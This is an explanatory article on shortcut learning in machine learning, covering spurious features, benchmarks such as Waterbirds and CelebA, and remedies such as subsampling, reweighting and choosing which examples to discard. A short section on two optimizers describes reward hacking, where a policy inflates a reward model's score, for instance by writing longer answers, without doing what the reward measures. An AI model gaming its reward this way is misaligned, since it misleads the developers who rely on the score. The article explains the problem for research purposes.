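# Discarding information on purpose to stop machine learning systems taking shortcuts

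## What is a shortcut, and why withhold information?

A machine learning system learns by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on some measure, usually the share of training examples it gets right. Nothing in that procedure restricts how it reaches the score. If photographs of boats nearly always contain blue water, a classifier can take a shortcut and find boats by looking for blue. It will do well on those photographs, but not on one of a boat on a trailer. In one family of remedies, the developer deliberately withholds some information from the system, so that the easy clue is missing or useless and the system has to use other clues to score well.

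*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defined shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more demanding conditions. One example is the rule "answer boat if the picture is blue". Blueness is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. The shape of the hull is a core feature because its link to the right answer holds wherever people will use the model.

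Which features count as core depends on the task. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of bird pictures, where someone sorting by species should ignore the habitat and someone sorting by habitat should ignore the bird. The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world, such as ducks spending time on water, from those created by careless data collection, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Better data collection can remove the signature problem, but it can't do much about the correlation between ducks and water.

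### Waterbirds and CelebA

The standard test case is an artificial one. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, cut birds out of an existing photograph collection and pasted them onto new backgrounds, either ocean and lake or forest. Seabirds and waterfowl got the label "waterbird", everything else "landbird". In the training set 95% of waterbirds sit on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The resulting counts, as *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) lists them, are:

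| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Each cell is a group, meaning the examples that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), ignores groups and chooses the model *f* with the lowest average loss over the *n* training examples, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a prediction is. A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of the training pictures right (4,555 of 4,795) but gets every picture in the two small groups wrong. These errors barely lower average accuracy, so researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

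Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, a standard image network of the time, on Waterbirds with ERM. Its accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighting the groups as in the training set) and 60.0% on the worst group. Their second image task used CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men. ERM reached 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Both networks had fitted nearly all of their training pictures, including the rare ones, so they had evidently memorized the exceptions without learning much from them. When the researchers stopped training on Waterbirds after one pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the pure background rule would give.

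Those numbers are out of date because newer methods do far better on Waterbirds. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026), which starts from models trained on images and text together, reports worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every waterbird in training has water behind it. The dataset remains a teaching example, and *HSFM* (2026) still uses it to illustrate how ERM relies on the background.

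### Why training favours one clue over another

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a clue's predictivity, which is how often it points to the right label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input.

*An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reports a simulation that varied how predictive a spurious attribute was, meaning how often it matched the label. Each of the 3,000 training points had 100 numbers that were noisy copies of the label and 100 that were noisy copies of the attribute. At a 90% match, with the copies of the attribute much less noisy than the copies of the label, models large enough to fit every training point had about 55% error on the worst group, even though training gave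 the small groups more weight. The best small model had 28.5% error on that group. At a 50% match, where the attribute carries no information about the label, the large models had lower error on the worst group than all the small ones.

Their explanation is that a large model can always reach zero training error, and tends to do so in the way that requires memorizing the fewest points. If the shortcut covers nine points in ten, the model can use it and memorize only the remaining tenth. When the researchers replaced the spurious numbers in the simulation with noise centred on zero, a simple form of withholding information, the harm from model size disappeared.

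Networks can favour a more available clue over a more predictive one. Hermann and colleagues built data with a core clue that was right 90% of the time and a shortcut that was right less often, then amplified the shortcut's signal in the input. With enough amplification, deep networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier for the same data did, even when it was the less predictive clue. Linear models showed almost no such bias, but adding one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. Size had the same effect in images. A network that had to classify by the colours of a circle and a square favoured the larger shape. This is one plausible reason why networks rely on the background rather than the bird when classifying pictures of birds.

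*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) uses a proof in a deliberately simple setting to show the mechanism step by step. Each input has *d* coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is the logical operation XOR applied to the first two coordinates, meaning it records whether they differ, so neither coordinate helps predict it alone. The third coordinate is the shortcut, and it equals the label except in a fraction λ of cases. A network can therefore predict the label perfectly by combining the first two coordinates, or almost perfectly by just reading the third. The network in the proof has two layers and trains by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on one random batch of examples at a time.

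In a brief first phase, each neuron's weight on the third coordinate comes to have the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut component then grows exponentially, starting well ahead of the XOR component. Once it is large, the network classifies most examples with a wide margin. Those examples contribute almost nothing to further updates, so the XOR component stalls. As *d* grows, accuracy at the point when the same network would have learned XOR without the shortcut approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut works and 0% on examples where it fails.

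The full theorem holds only for an extreme correlation, where λ shrinks faster than 1/log *d* and the exceptions become a vanishing share of the data. Only the early part of the argument, which shows that the network learns the shortcut first, holds for a constant λ. In simulations with constant λ and 100 coordinates, some neurons learned XOR later in training, around step 500, while others kept the shortcut. There is therefore stronger support for the shortcut being learned first than for it being permanent.

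In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) argue that gradient descent on the whole dataset favours shortcuts, while the noise of small batches favours core features. The conflict with the XOR proof is probably smaller than it looks, because the proof requires batches large enough to average most of that noise away, which makes it closer to training on the whole dataset. Li and colleagues also assume that separate core and shortcut subnetworks exist.

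Predictivity and availability are not fully separable in practice either. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that the measured availability of a shortcut rose with the strength of its correlation.

### When more data helps, and when it does not

An obvious response to a bad clue is to collect more data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a way to tell when that should work. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions before complicated ones, and they model it as a cost in bits. A rule costs *L* bits to describe, plus *D* extra bits for each training example because its predictions are imperfect. With *N* examples the total is *L* + *N*·*D*, and training should settle on the rule with the lowest total. If the core rule is more complex but predicts better, it overtakes the shortcut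 at

*N* = (*L*core − *L*shortcut) / (*D*shortcut − *D*core).

They tested the formula on handwritten digits with a misleading colour and, in some experiments, a watermark. Across configurations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The formula also describes the reverse case, where the unreliable clue is more predictive but hard to learn, like a large bank of watermark patterns. The network then relies on the digit's shape when the dataset is small and on the watermark when it is larger.

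Even when the core clue is perfect, networks can need a lot of data to learn it. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) gave networks five easy clues, each right 60% of the time, and one perfect clue, a parity, meaning whether a hidden half of a string of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. With 8,000 training examples, the networks fitted their data almost completely but still struggled to use a perfect clue of 10 bits or more, or of 14 bits when the easy clues were simplest. The same number of examples was enough to learn a 16-bit parity on its own. The easy clues also make the input longer, so distraction may not be the only cause. Fresh examples in every batch helped the simpler of the two network types but often hurt the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which at this small scale trained more slowly on more varied data.

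### The two-clue example

Availability makes shortcuts worse, but predictivity alone is enough to cause the problem. In a simple example, the label is a fair coin flip. A core clue agrees with the label 90% of the time and a shortcut agrees 95% of the time, independently of each other given the label. Then conditions change, and the shortcut agrees with the label only 5% of the time.

| Core clue | Shortcut | Share in training | Share after the change |
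|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 85.5% | 4.5% |
| wrong | right | 9.5% | 0.5% |
| right | wrong | 4.5% | 85.5% |
| wrong | wrong | 0.5% | 9.5% |

When the two clues disagree in training, the shortcut is right about twice as often as the core clue (9.5% of all examples against 4.5%). The best predictor therefore always follows the shortcut and scores 95%. The core clue can affect how confident that predictor should be, but not its answer. After the change, it scores 5%, while a predictor that follows the core clue still scores 90%.

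The predictor is optimal for the data it came from, so no learning error has occurred. More data of the same kind would only confirm it, and testing on held-out examples from the same source would not reveal the shortcut. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, prove a related result for linear regression: the amount of regularization (a penalty on large weights) that minimizes ordinary test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature is still rising. In that setting, a developer who tunes for the best ordinary test score is tuning towards some use of the shortcut.

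Withholding the shortcut lowers accuracy by five points under training conditions and raises it by 85 points after the change. If a fraction *p* of future inputs comes from the changed conditions, the shortcut rule scores 95 − 90*p* percent on average and the core rule scores 90, so withholding the shortcut gives higher average accuracy once *p* exceeds 1/18, or about 5.6%. It also raises worst-group accuracy from 0% to 90%, because the shortcut rule scores 0% in the groups where the shortcut is wrong, however rare they are, and the core rule scores 90% in every group.

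### What a developer can take away

Subsampling drops training examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label until it agrees only half the time and so predicts nothing. Reweighting instead keeps every example but counts the small groups more heavily. Masking removes, blanks or randomizes part of each input, for instance by painting over the background behind the bird. Truncation shortens the context, the feedback or the time horizon, which helps when the unreliable clue lies beyond the cut. Developers can also intervene inside the model. An information bottleneck limits how many bits about the input the internal representation may keep, and concept erasure alters the representation so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a named attribute from it.

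Choosing what to withhold almost always depends on side information, meaning knowledge from outside the training data about which features are spurious. In the two-clue example, the training data would look exactly the same if the 95% clue were the dependable one. A developer who discarded that clue would then lose five points of accuracy and gain nothing. Even discarding the right feature can fail if the data still contain a proxy, a feature from which the model can partly or wholly reconstruct the missing one.

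### Two optimizers

How much withholding information helps also depends on the optimizer, meaning whatever is searching for a higher score. In every experiment above, the optimizer is a training algorithm fitting a model to fixed data. The algorithm cannot change the shares in the table, and if the developer blanks the shortcut and no proxy remains, it cannot rebuild the shortcut from the remaining data.

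A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In reinforcement learning it produces its own data by acting, receiving a reward, and shifting towards whatever earned more. Suppose people rate a set of written answers, and length happens to match their verdicts 95% of the time. A developer fits a reward model to those ratings so that it predicts human preferences, then uses its scores to train a policy. The reward model learns from fixed data and may well use length as a shortcut. The policy, however, can make any answer long, so long answers soon include bad ones too, and the correlation breaks without any change in the outside world. Raising the measured reward in this way, without doing what the reward was meant to measure, is called reward hacking.

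Hiding length from the reward model stops the policy from raising its score by writing longer answers. But training still pushes the policy toward whatever else the score rewards, perhaps a confident tone or a tidy layout, and it can reach combinations that no rater ever saw. A developer can check how well the remaining features predict the hidden one in a fixed dataset, but can't do this in advance for a policy's outputs, because they don't exist until training produces them.

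## How does throwing away training examples weaken a shortcut?

Subsampling breaks the link between the shortcut and the label without altering any pictures. In the group-balanced version, the developer keeps all of the smallest group, randomly selects the same number of examples from each other group, and trains as usual on this reduced dataset.

Suppose the two-clue example describes 1,000 photographs, half of them of boats. The shortcut is the colour blue and the core clue is the shape of a hull. There are 475 boats with blue in the picture, 25 boats without it, 25 other pictures with blue and 475 without. Balancing keeps 25 from each group, or 100 photographs. On average they divide like this:

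| Hull clue | Blue clue | Before balancing | After balancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 855 | 45 |
| wrong | right | 95 | 5 |
| right | wrong | 45 | 45 |
| wrong | wrong | 5 | 5 |

All 900 discarded photographs come from the rows where blue gives the right answer. In the remaining 100, a rule that follows blue gets 50 right, no better than a coin flip, while a rule that follows the hull gets 90. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Balancing cuts the mutual information between blue and the label from 0.71 bits to zero, while the figure for the hull clue stays at 0.53 bits.

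Balancing also neutralizes any proxy linked to the label only through the blue, such as ripples on the water. It does nothing about a second, unrelated shortcut unless the developer includes that shortcut when defining the groups. Two yes-or-no shortcuts and two labels already make eight groups, and the smallest may contain very few examples.

A developer can also keep all the photographs and reweight them, dividing each one's loss by its group's share of the data, so that a boat without blue counts 19 times as much as a boat with it. The weighted totals then have the same proportions as the last column of the table. Reweighting and discarding examples have much the same effect on a small model, but they can give very different results for a large network.

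### Dropping examples or reweighting them

Researchers had long used subsampling when classes differed in size, and earlier work had concluded that reweighting was usually at least as good. The case for subsampling against shortcuts in large networks goes back to a 2020 paper by Sagawa and colleagues on overparameterization, which means using models bigger than they need to be to fit every training example. They trained networks of increasing width on CelebA and fitted linear classifiers to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of image features on Waterbirds. Every model used the reweighted loss.

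Average error fell as the models grew, but worst-group error rose. On CelebA, the narrowest network had 25.6% error on its worst group, while the networks wide enough to fit every training picture had more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had 26.6% worst-group error, while the models with zero training error had at least 42.4%.

With subsampling, larger models did better on both measures. The comparison on CelebA was:

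| Model | Training data | Average error | Worst-group error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | subsampled, 3.4% of the pictures | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| Small | all pictures, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |

After its developers threw away more than 96% of the data, the large network did about as well on average as the best reweighted model and much better on the worst group. Its average error was still higher than the 4.6% from ordinary training on all the pictures, though that training left worst-group error above 50%.

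The explanation is that large models tend to fit their training data by memorizing as few points as they can, as described earlier. In the boat example, a model that follows blue must memorize the 50 photographs where blue gives the wrong answer, and a model that follows the hull must memorize 100, so blue requires less memorization. After subsampling, blue still leaves 50 exceptions but the hull leaves only 10, so the hull now requires less. Reweighting leaves the counts at 50 and 100. It raises the penalty for getting an exception wrong, but a network that has memorized the exception incurs no penalty.

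Sagawa and colleagues made this precise for a linear model. Each input has one core feature, one spurious feature and *N* features of pure noise. When *N* is very large, the noise patterns of different examples barely overlap, so the model can memorize one example by putting weight on its noise pattern without affecting the others. Each memorized example makes the weight vector longer. Training without regularization ends at the shortest weight vector that fits every example with a fixed margin. If *n*min examples out of *n* contradict the shortcut, the squared length of the best shortcut solution grows at most in proportion to *n*min, while the squared length of any solution using only the core feature grows at least in proportion to *n*. The shortcut solution is therefore shorter when exceptions are rare enough.

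This end point is called the maximum-margin classifier, because it puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest points on either side. Multiplying an example's loss by 19 doesn't move the example, so the nearest points and the boundary stay the same. Deleting examples can change which points are nearest, and so move the boundary.

The theorem assumes extreme conditions. At least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples must agree with the shortcut, compared with 95% on Waterbirds, and the spurious number must be much less noisy than the core one. A large enough model then has at least 67% error on its worst group, while in one such case a reweighted model without noise features, which it could use to memorize examples, has less than 25%. The paper also notes that a core rule might lose to the shortcut for a different reason, because it is accurate but complicated.

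Reweighting can still work for large models if a strong penalty on large weights stops the model from reaching zero training error, because the group weights then matter again. In the same paper, this penalty greatly reduced worst-group error for large reweighted models but raised average error somewhat. On CelebA, a small model still did best. Subsampled models did reasonably well at most penalty strengths, which makes them easier to tune.

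### Simple balancing and more elaborate methods

Those networks were small even for 2020. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues ran a broader comparison with ResNet-50 and BERT, a 2018 language model. Besides CelebA and Waterbirds, they used two text datasets. In CivilComments, the model has to spot toxic comments, and the spurious feature is whether a comment mentions a group such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI, the model has to decide whether the second of two sentences contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the spurious feature is a negation word such as "never" in the second sentence.

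The most elaborate method in the comparison was group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which keeps shifting weight during training to whichever groups currently have the highest loss. Another method, Just Train Twice, doesn't use group labels in training. It trains a first model briefly, then trains a second one with extra copies of the examples that the first got wrong. Each method got 50 random combinations of settings on each dataset, with five runs per combination. Worst-group accuracy, in percent, was:

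| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Just Train Twice | 75.6 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Reweighting by group | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Subsampling by group | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Subsampling comes within two points of group DRO on average, and MultiNLI accounts for the whole gap. Only about 7% of the training pairs in MultiNLI have a negation word in the second sentence, so the shortcut doesn't help on most of the data and a model has to learn other clues. Cutting all six groups to the size of the smallest, which has 1,521 pairs, discards more than 95% of the dataset to remove a mild problem. Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that this explains the gap, which is consistent with the numbers.

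Reweighting does nearly as well as subsampling in this table, which seems to contradict the 2020 result, but here the researchers could choose strong regularization and stop training early. When they considered only runs with weak regularization and no early stopping, reweighting lost 12 points of worst-group accuracy on average, group DRO lost 10.3, and subsampling lost 1.5. Early stopping also makes reweighting more like subsampling. Their version of reweighting draws rare examples more often instead of multiplying their loss, so after a few passes the model has seen every rare example many times but only some of the common ones. Subsampling was also much faster, taking a median of 5 minutes per pass through its data, compared with 33 for reweighting and 39 for group DRO.

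Group labels mattered most for choosing among trained models. Every figure in the table comes from picking the settings and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on a separate validation set, which requires group labels for that set. Picking by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy by 15.6 points for ERM, 17.2 for reweighting, 14.9 for group DRO and 10.4 for subsampling. Using group labels to subsample the training data gained only 5.3 points over ERM. Model selection probably also explains much of why ERM scored 79.7% on CelebA here and 41.1% in the 2019 experiments. A developer who can get only a few hundred group labels would do better to use them for validation than for training.

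### Larger samples have more extreme points

The memorization account treats the shortcut and the core feature as competing ways to fit the data. Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, found a second, geometric reason that subsampling helps. The points nearest the boundary are the extreme members of each class, and a larger sample usually includes members that are more extreme.

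The effect appears even with one feature, two classes of unequal size and no shortcut. Suppose the majority class has 10,000 points drawn from a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) centred on −4, and the minority class has 100 points drawn from one centred on +4, both with a standard deviation of 1. By symmetry, the fairest boundary is at 0. The maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the rightmost majority point and the leftmost minority point. The largest of *n* draws is roughly the level that one draw in *n* exceeds, which is 3.72 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 draws and 2.33 for 100. So the rightmost majority point is near −4 + 3.72 = −0.28, the leftmost minority point is near 4 − 2.33 = 1.67, and the maximum-margin boundary is at about 0.70.

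The larger class has pushed the boundary towards the smaller one. The model misclassifies about one in 2,100 new minority examples, compared with one in 31,600 for a boundary at 0. If the developer keeps only 100 majority points, both classes reach about 2.33 standard deviations from their centres, and the boundary returns to around 0. It still varies from draw to draw, typically by about 0.3, because it depends on only two points.

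The effect disappears when the data are uniform. If each class spreads evenly over an interval of width 1, the most extreme of 100 points is typically about 0.01 from the edge, and the most extreme of 10,000 is about 0.0001 away. Neither can go beyond the edge, so the large class shifts the boundary by only about 0.005. The boundary from a balanced sample of 100 per class has random errors of the same size, so discarding data doesn't help. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that for distributions with a hard edge, the subsampled boundary has a fixed chance of being at least as far off as the full-data one, however large the dataset.

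When the classes are balanced but the groups within them are not, the boundary tilts instead of shifting. In the two-dimensional version, each group is a round cloud of points. The label moves the cloud's centre along one axis and the shortcut moves it along the other. Clouds with more points reach further. If the extra reach is more than twice the distance the shortcut moves a group's centre, the model learns the same tilted boundary as it would without the minority groups. With uniformly distributed data, the model learns to ignore the shortcut even when the groups are unequal in size.

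This condition limits how much the theorem explains. With groups of 10,000 and 100, the extra reach is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the result covers only shortcuts that move a group's centre by less than about 0.7. Such a shortcut is more like a faint clue than an obvious background. The theory also assumes a linear classifier, groups with identical shapes, training data that a straight boundary can separate perfectly, and training that reaches the maximum-margin solution. The errors in the worked example are tiny fractions of a percent, whereas real worst-group errors reach tens of percent.

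The paper tests this idea on features from a ResNet-50. Retraining the network's last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The gains were about as large after reducing the features to the four most important directions, along which the groups had visible tails. These results are consistent with the theory, but also with most other explanations of why balance helps.

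In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) more directly tested their initial hypothesis that retraining the last layer works by moving it to the maximum-margin solution. Their results with ResNet-50 and BERT on the same four benchmarks went against it. A group's margin was a poor guide to its test accuracy, with correlations of about 0.3 on Waterbirds, 0.5 on CelebA and 0 on CivilComments. The last layer still had not reached the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of training steps.

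Group balance did predict accuracy. Retraining helped when the new data were better balanced than the original training data, and otherwise had little effect or did harm. Hill and colleagues' results therefore support balancing but weaken the geometric explanation for it. They also weaken the argument that group weights have no effect on large networks, because that argument relies on the same end point. In practice, developers stop training long before that point, when the weights can still make a difference.

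### The rare examples set the limit

Discarding 900 of 1,000 photographs seems to waste information. Chatterji, Haque and Hashimoto (2023), in *Undersampling is a Minimax Optimal Robustness Intervention in Nonparametric Classification*, asked whether any algorithm could make good use of the discarded examples. They measured excess risk, the amount by which a classifier's error exceeds that of the best possible classifier, on test data drawn equally from a majority and a minority group. They judged each algorithm by the hardest problem in a given family and looked for the algorithm that did best, which is what "minimax" means.

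Their first case is class imbalance. Each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and the only restriction is that each class's probability density can't change faster than a fixed rate. For every algorithm, there is then a problem on which the excess risk is at least

1 / (600 · *n*min^(1/3)),

where *n*min is the number of minority examples. The number of majority examples doesn't appear. Even with unlimited majority data, the learner would know the majority density perfectly and still be unsure where the minority density rises above it.

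A simple method reaches this limit. It discards majority examples until the classes are the same size, cuts the interval into roughly *n*min^(1/3) bins, and predicts the most common label in each bin. Its excess risk is at most a constant divided by *n*min^(1/3), so no algorithm can improve on it by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Halving the bound takes eight times as many minority examples. But the constants are loose. With 50 minority examples, the lower limit is below 0.05 percentage points, so the theorem shows how fast error can fall, not how large it will be.

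The second case is closer to shortcuts. The two groups have different inputs but share the same rule linking input to label. The limit now depends on the overlap τ, which is 0 if the groups have no inputs in common and 1 if their inputs have the same distribution:

1 / (200 · (*n*min(2 − τ) + *n*maj·τ)^(1/3)).

With 50 minority and 950 majority examples, the quantity inside the brackets is 100 when τ is 0, the same as the size of the balanced dataset. At an overlap of 0.01 it is 109, so the 900 majority examples that balancing discards add almost nothing. At an overlap of 0.5 it is 550, so discarding them wastes a lot of useful data.

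The theorem applies to a real shortcut only if the groups share the same rule for assigning labels. They can in Waterbirds, because the bird determines the label whatever is behind it. They don't in the two-clue example, because the core clue is sometimes wrong. A photograph with a hull and no blue is always a boat if it comes from the groups where blue misleads, and never a boat if it comes from the groups where blue is right. The theorem also describes only the worst case. An algorithm designed with some knowledge of the problem, for instance that backgrounds don't matter, can use what it learns from ducks on water to recognize ducks on land. Chatterji and colleagues also conclude that beating subsampling requires knowledge of how the groups differ.

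They also tested the prediction on neural networks, using 2,500 pictures of cats and 500 of dogs and holding out 20% for validation. All the networks used loss functions designed for unequal classes. Adding only dog pictures raised accuracy by about 6 points, while adding only cat pictures did little and sometimes lowered it. Adding both in the original ratio raised accuracy by less than 2 points more than adding dogs alone. This supports the theory for small image networks trained on classes of unequal size, but the experiment didn't include a shortcut.

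### Does subsampling still compete with large pretrained models?

All the results so far except those of Hill and colleagues predate 2025, and most developers now fine-tune large pretrained models, which have often learned the core feature before they see the new data. In *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024) showed that the balancing method still mattered for such models. They fine-tuned BERT and ConvNeXt-V2, a newer image network, and balanced only the classes. In long training runs on CelebA and CivilComments, drawing rare-class examples more often or giving them more weight eventually left worst-group accuracy no better than without balancing. They attribute this to overfitting on the few minority examples that the model sees repeatedly.

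Dropping examples worked well on CelebA but did harm on Waterbirds. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so equalizing the two classes cuts the 184 landbirds on water to about 56. Balancing the groups would have avoided that loss. A compromise that discards part of the larger class and then draws evenly from what remains beat every other method on Waterbirds and CivilComments. Larger pretrained models generally did better on their worst group, but only with suitable balancing.

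*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for testing models on data from several sources, cites a 2024 study that found that fine-tuning pretrained models on a small balanced dataset could make them significantly more robust than fine-tuning them on a large imbalanced one.

But balance matters more for some attributes than for others. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) kept the amount of fine-tuning data fixed and varied each subgroup's share from none to all of it. In a chest X-ray model, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the fine-tuning data included any. In a model for skin lesions, accuracy on images from one source was almost 10% lower when the fine-tuning data had none from that source.

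They traced the difference to the pretrained model's internal representation. If two subgroups with the same label look almost identical there, changing their shares can hardly affect accuracy. They proved that when the subgroups' distributions in that representation differ by at most ε in total variation distance (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), changing the shares moves a subgroup's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy.

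The pattern also held in two radiology models, each pretrained on more than a million images. Balancing by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised subgroup accuracy by about 3 points, while balancing by gender or race had little effect. A developer can measure this separation before deciding whether to discard examples. The experiments varied how common each subgroup was, not how strongly it predicted the label, so they are only indirect evidence about shortcuts.

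Exactly equal group sizes may not be the right target either. On MultiNLI, Hill and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a separate weight for each example. In its best models, the groups had unequal total weight, and examples within the same group had different weights.

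*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) also weights examples individually. Among methods that use group labels only for validation, it had the best worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a set of coloured digits, and it matched or beat several methods that use group labels for the whole training set. On Waterbirds, it gives low weight to pictures whose background strongly matches the label, which come from the groups that subsampling cuts. But even in those groups, it gives fairly high weight to pictures whose background is between land and water, while subsampling discards them as readily as any others.

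## Which examples should go if the shortcut is unlabelled?

To balance the groups, a developer must know which photographs contain blue. Discarding photographs at random doesn't require that knowledge, but it leaves the correlation as it was. A random tenth of the 1,000 photographs contains, on average, 47.5 boats with blue and 2.5 without, so blue still gives the right answer 95% of the time. There is also about a 7% chance that the sample contains no boats without blue.

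In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) trained models on a random 10% of each of four image datasets. On all four, worst-group accuracy was lower than with the full dataset. On Waterbirds, it fell from 81.2% to 62.2%, while average accuracy fell by only about one point.

Without shortcut labels, choosing the right examples to discard requires some other signal. Most methods use difficulty, meaning how badly a network does on an example during training.

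### Keeping the hard examples

A common difficulty score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct answer. With two classes, an example scores 0.14 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 90%, and 1.27 if it gives it 10%. When a network relies on blue to recognise boats, boats without blue get high scores, so keeping the highest-scoring examples should keep these exceptions.

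Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested this on ten datasets. A coreset is a small subset of the data, chosen so that a model trained on it does about as well as one trained on everything. The researchers compared five difficulty scores and several selection rules, and measured each coreset's bias by dividing the spurious feature's frequency within a class by its frequency overall. A balanced dataset has a bias of 1. In the boat example, blue appears in 95% of boats and 50% of all photographs, so the bias is 1.9.

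The effect on bias depended on the score. In UrbanCars-C, where the shortcut is an object that appears alongside the car, the bias was 1.92 in a random 10% of the data, 1.54 in the hardest 10% by EL2N, and 2.0 in the easiest 10%, which had almost no exceptions to the shortcut. With scores based on an example's position in a pretrained network's representation, the bias was 1.92 or 1.93 under every rule.

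Lower bias did not reliably bring better worst-group accuracy. These are results, in percent, for coresets with 40% of the data:

| Dataset | Random | Hardest by EL2N | Easiest by EL2N | Group-balanced (uses labels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 62.0 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 84.4 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 | 30.2 | 83.3 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 | 58.6 | 78.5 |
| CivilComments | 77.4 | 63.0 | 43.2 | 72.0 |
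| MultiNLI | 60.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 57.6 |
| CelebA | 58.9 | 38.3 | 79.0 | 71.1 |

Keeping the hardest examples did better than keeping a random selection on six of the ten datasets, the same on one and worse on three. Keeping the easiest examples did worse than random on every dataset except CelebA. When a shortcut may be present, keeping easy examples is therefore usually a mistake, but keeping hard ones is only moderately likely to help.

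Keeping the hardest examples is less likely to help when the coreset is very small. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-C, it helped only when the coreset held more than about 10% of the data, and on MetaShift and CivilComments, more than about 40%. To find out why, Dharmasiri and colleagues used group labels to build coresets with identical group sizes. Taking the hardest examples within each group gave worse results than taking random or easy ones. Some very hard examples are mislabelled or too unusual to teach the network anything general, and these make up a large share of a small coreset. Leaving out the hardest 3% improved results in some of the worst cases.

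### Dropping the hard examples

Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, recommend the opposite for weaker shortcuts. In their main example, a network learns to classify CelebA faces by gender. A tenth of the men in the training set wear glasses, and none of the women do. Glasses don't help the network classify most of the men, but it learns the shortcut anyway, and its accuracy on women with glasses drops sharply.

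Methods such as Just Train Twice, which look for exceptions among a first model's mistakes, are of little use here. Early in training, the network does about equally well on men with and without glasses, even when half the men wear them, so the difficulty of an example doesn't indicate whether it shows glasses.

It does help to identify which examples of men with glasses cause the network to learn the shortcut. Mulchandani and Kim trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ranked the pictures by difficulty. They drew a line through 100 pictures of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time they drew the same line on pictures of another class. The new network misclassified almost none of these test pictures as the marked class when the 100 training pictures were the easiest in their class, but nearly all of them when the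 100 were the hardest.

If the object in a picture is easy to recognize, using the line does little to reduce the error further. The network learned to use the line in the first few passes even from the easy pictures, but later stopped relying on it. With hard pictures, the line remained the easiest way to reduce the error, and the network kept using it.

The same pattern held for the glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, with no significant loss of overall accuracy. Removing up to 97% of the men with glasses, starting with the easiest, had no effect. A developer can use this without knowing who wears glasses. Because a weak shortcut is spread evenly over easy and hard examples, dropping the hardest examples of each class also drops the harmful ones. This worked on CelebA and on a set of ImageNet photographs in which networks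 mistook dog sleds for skis because both appear in snow.

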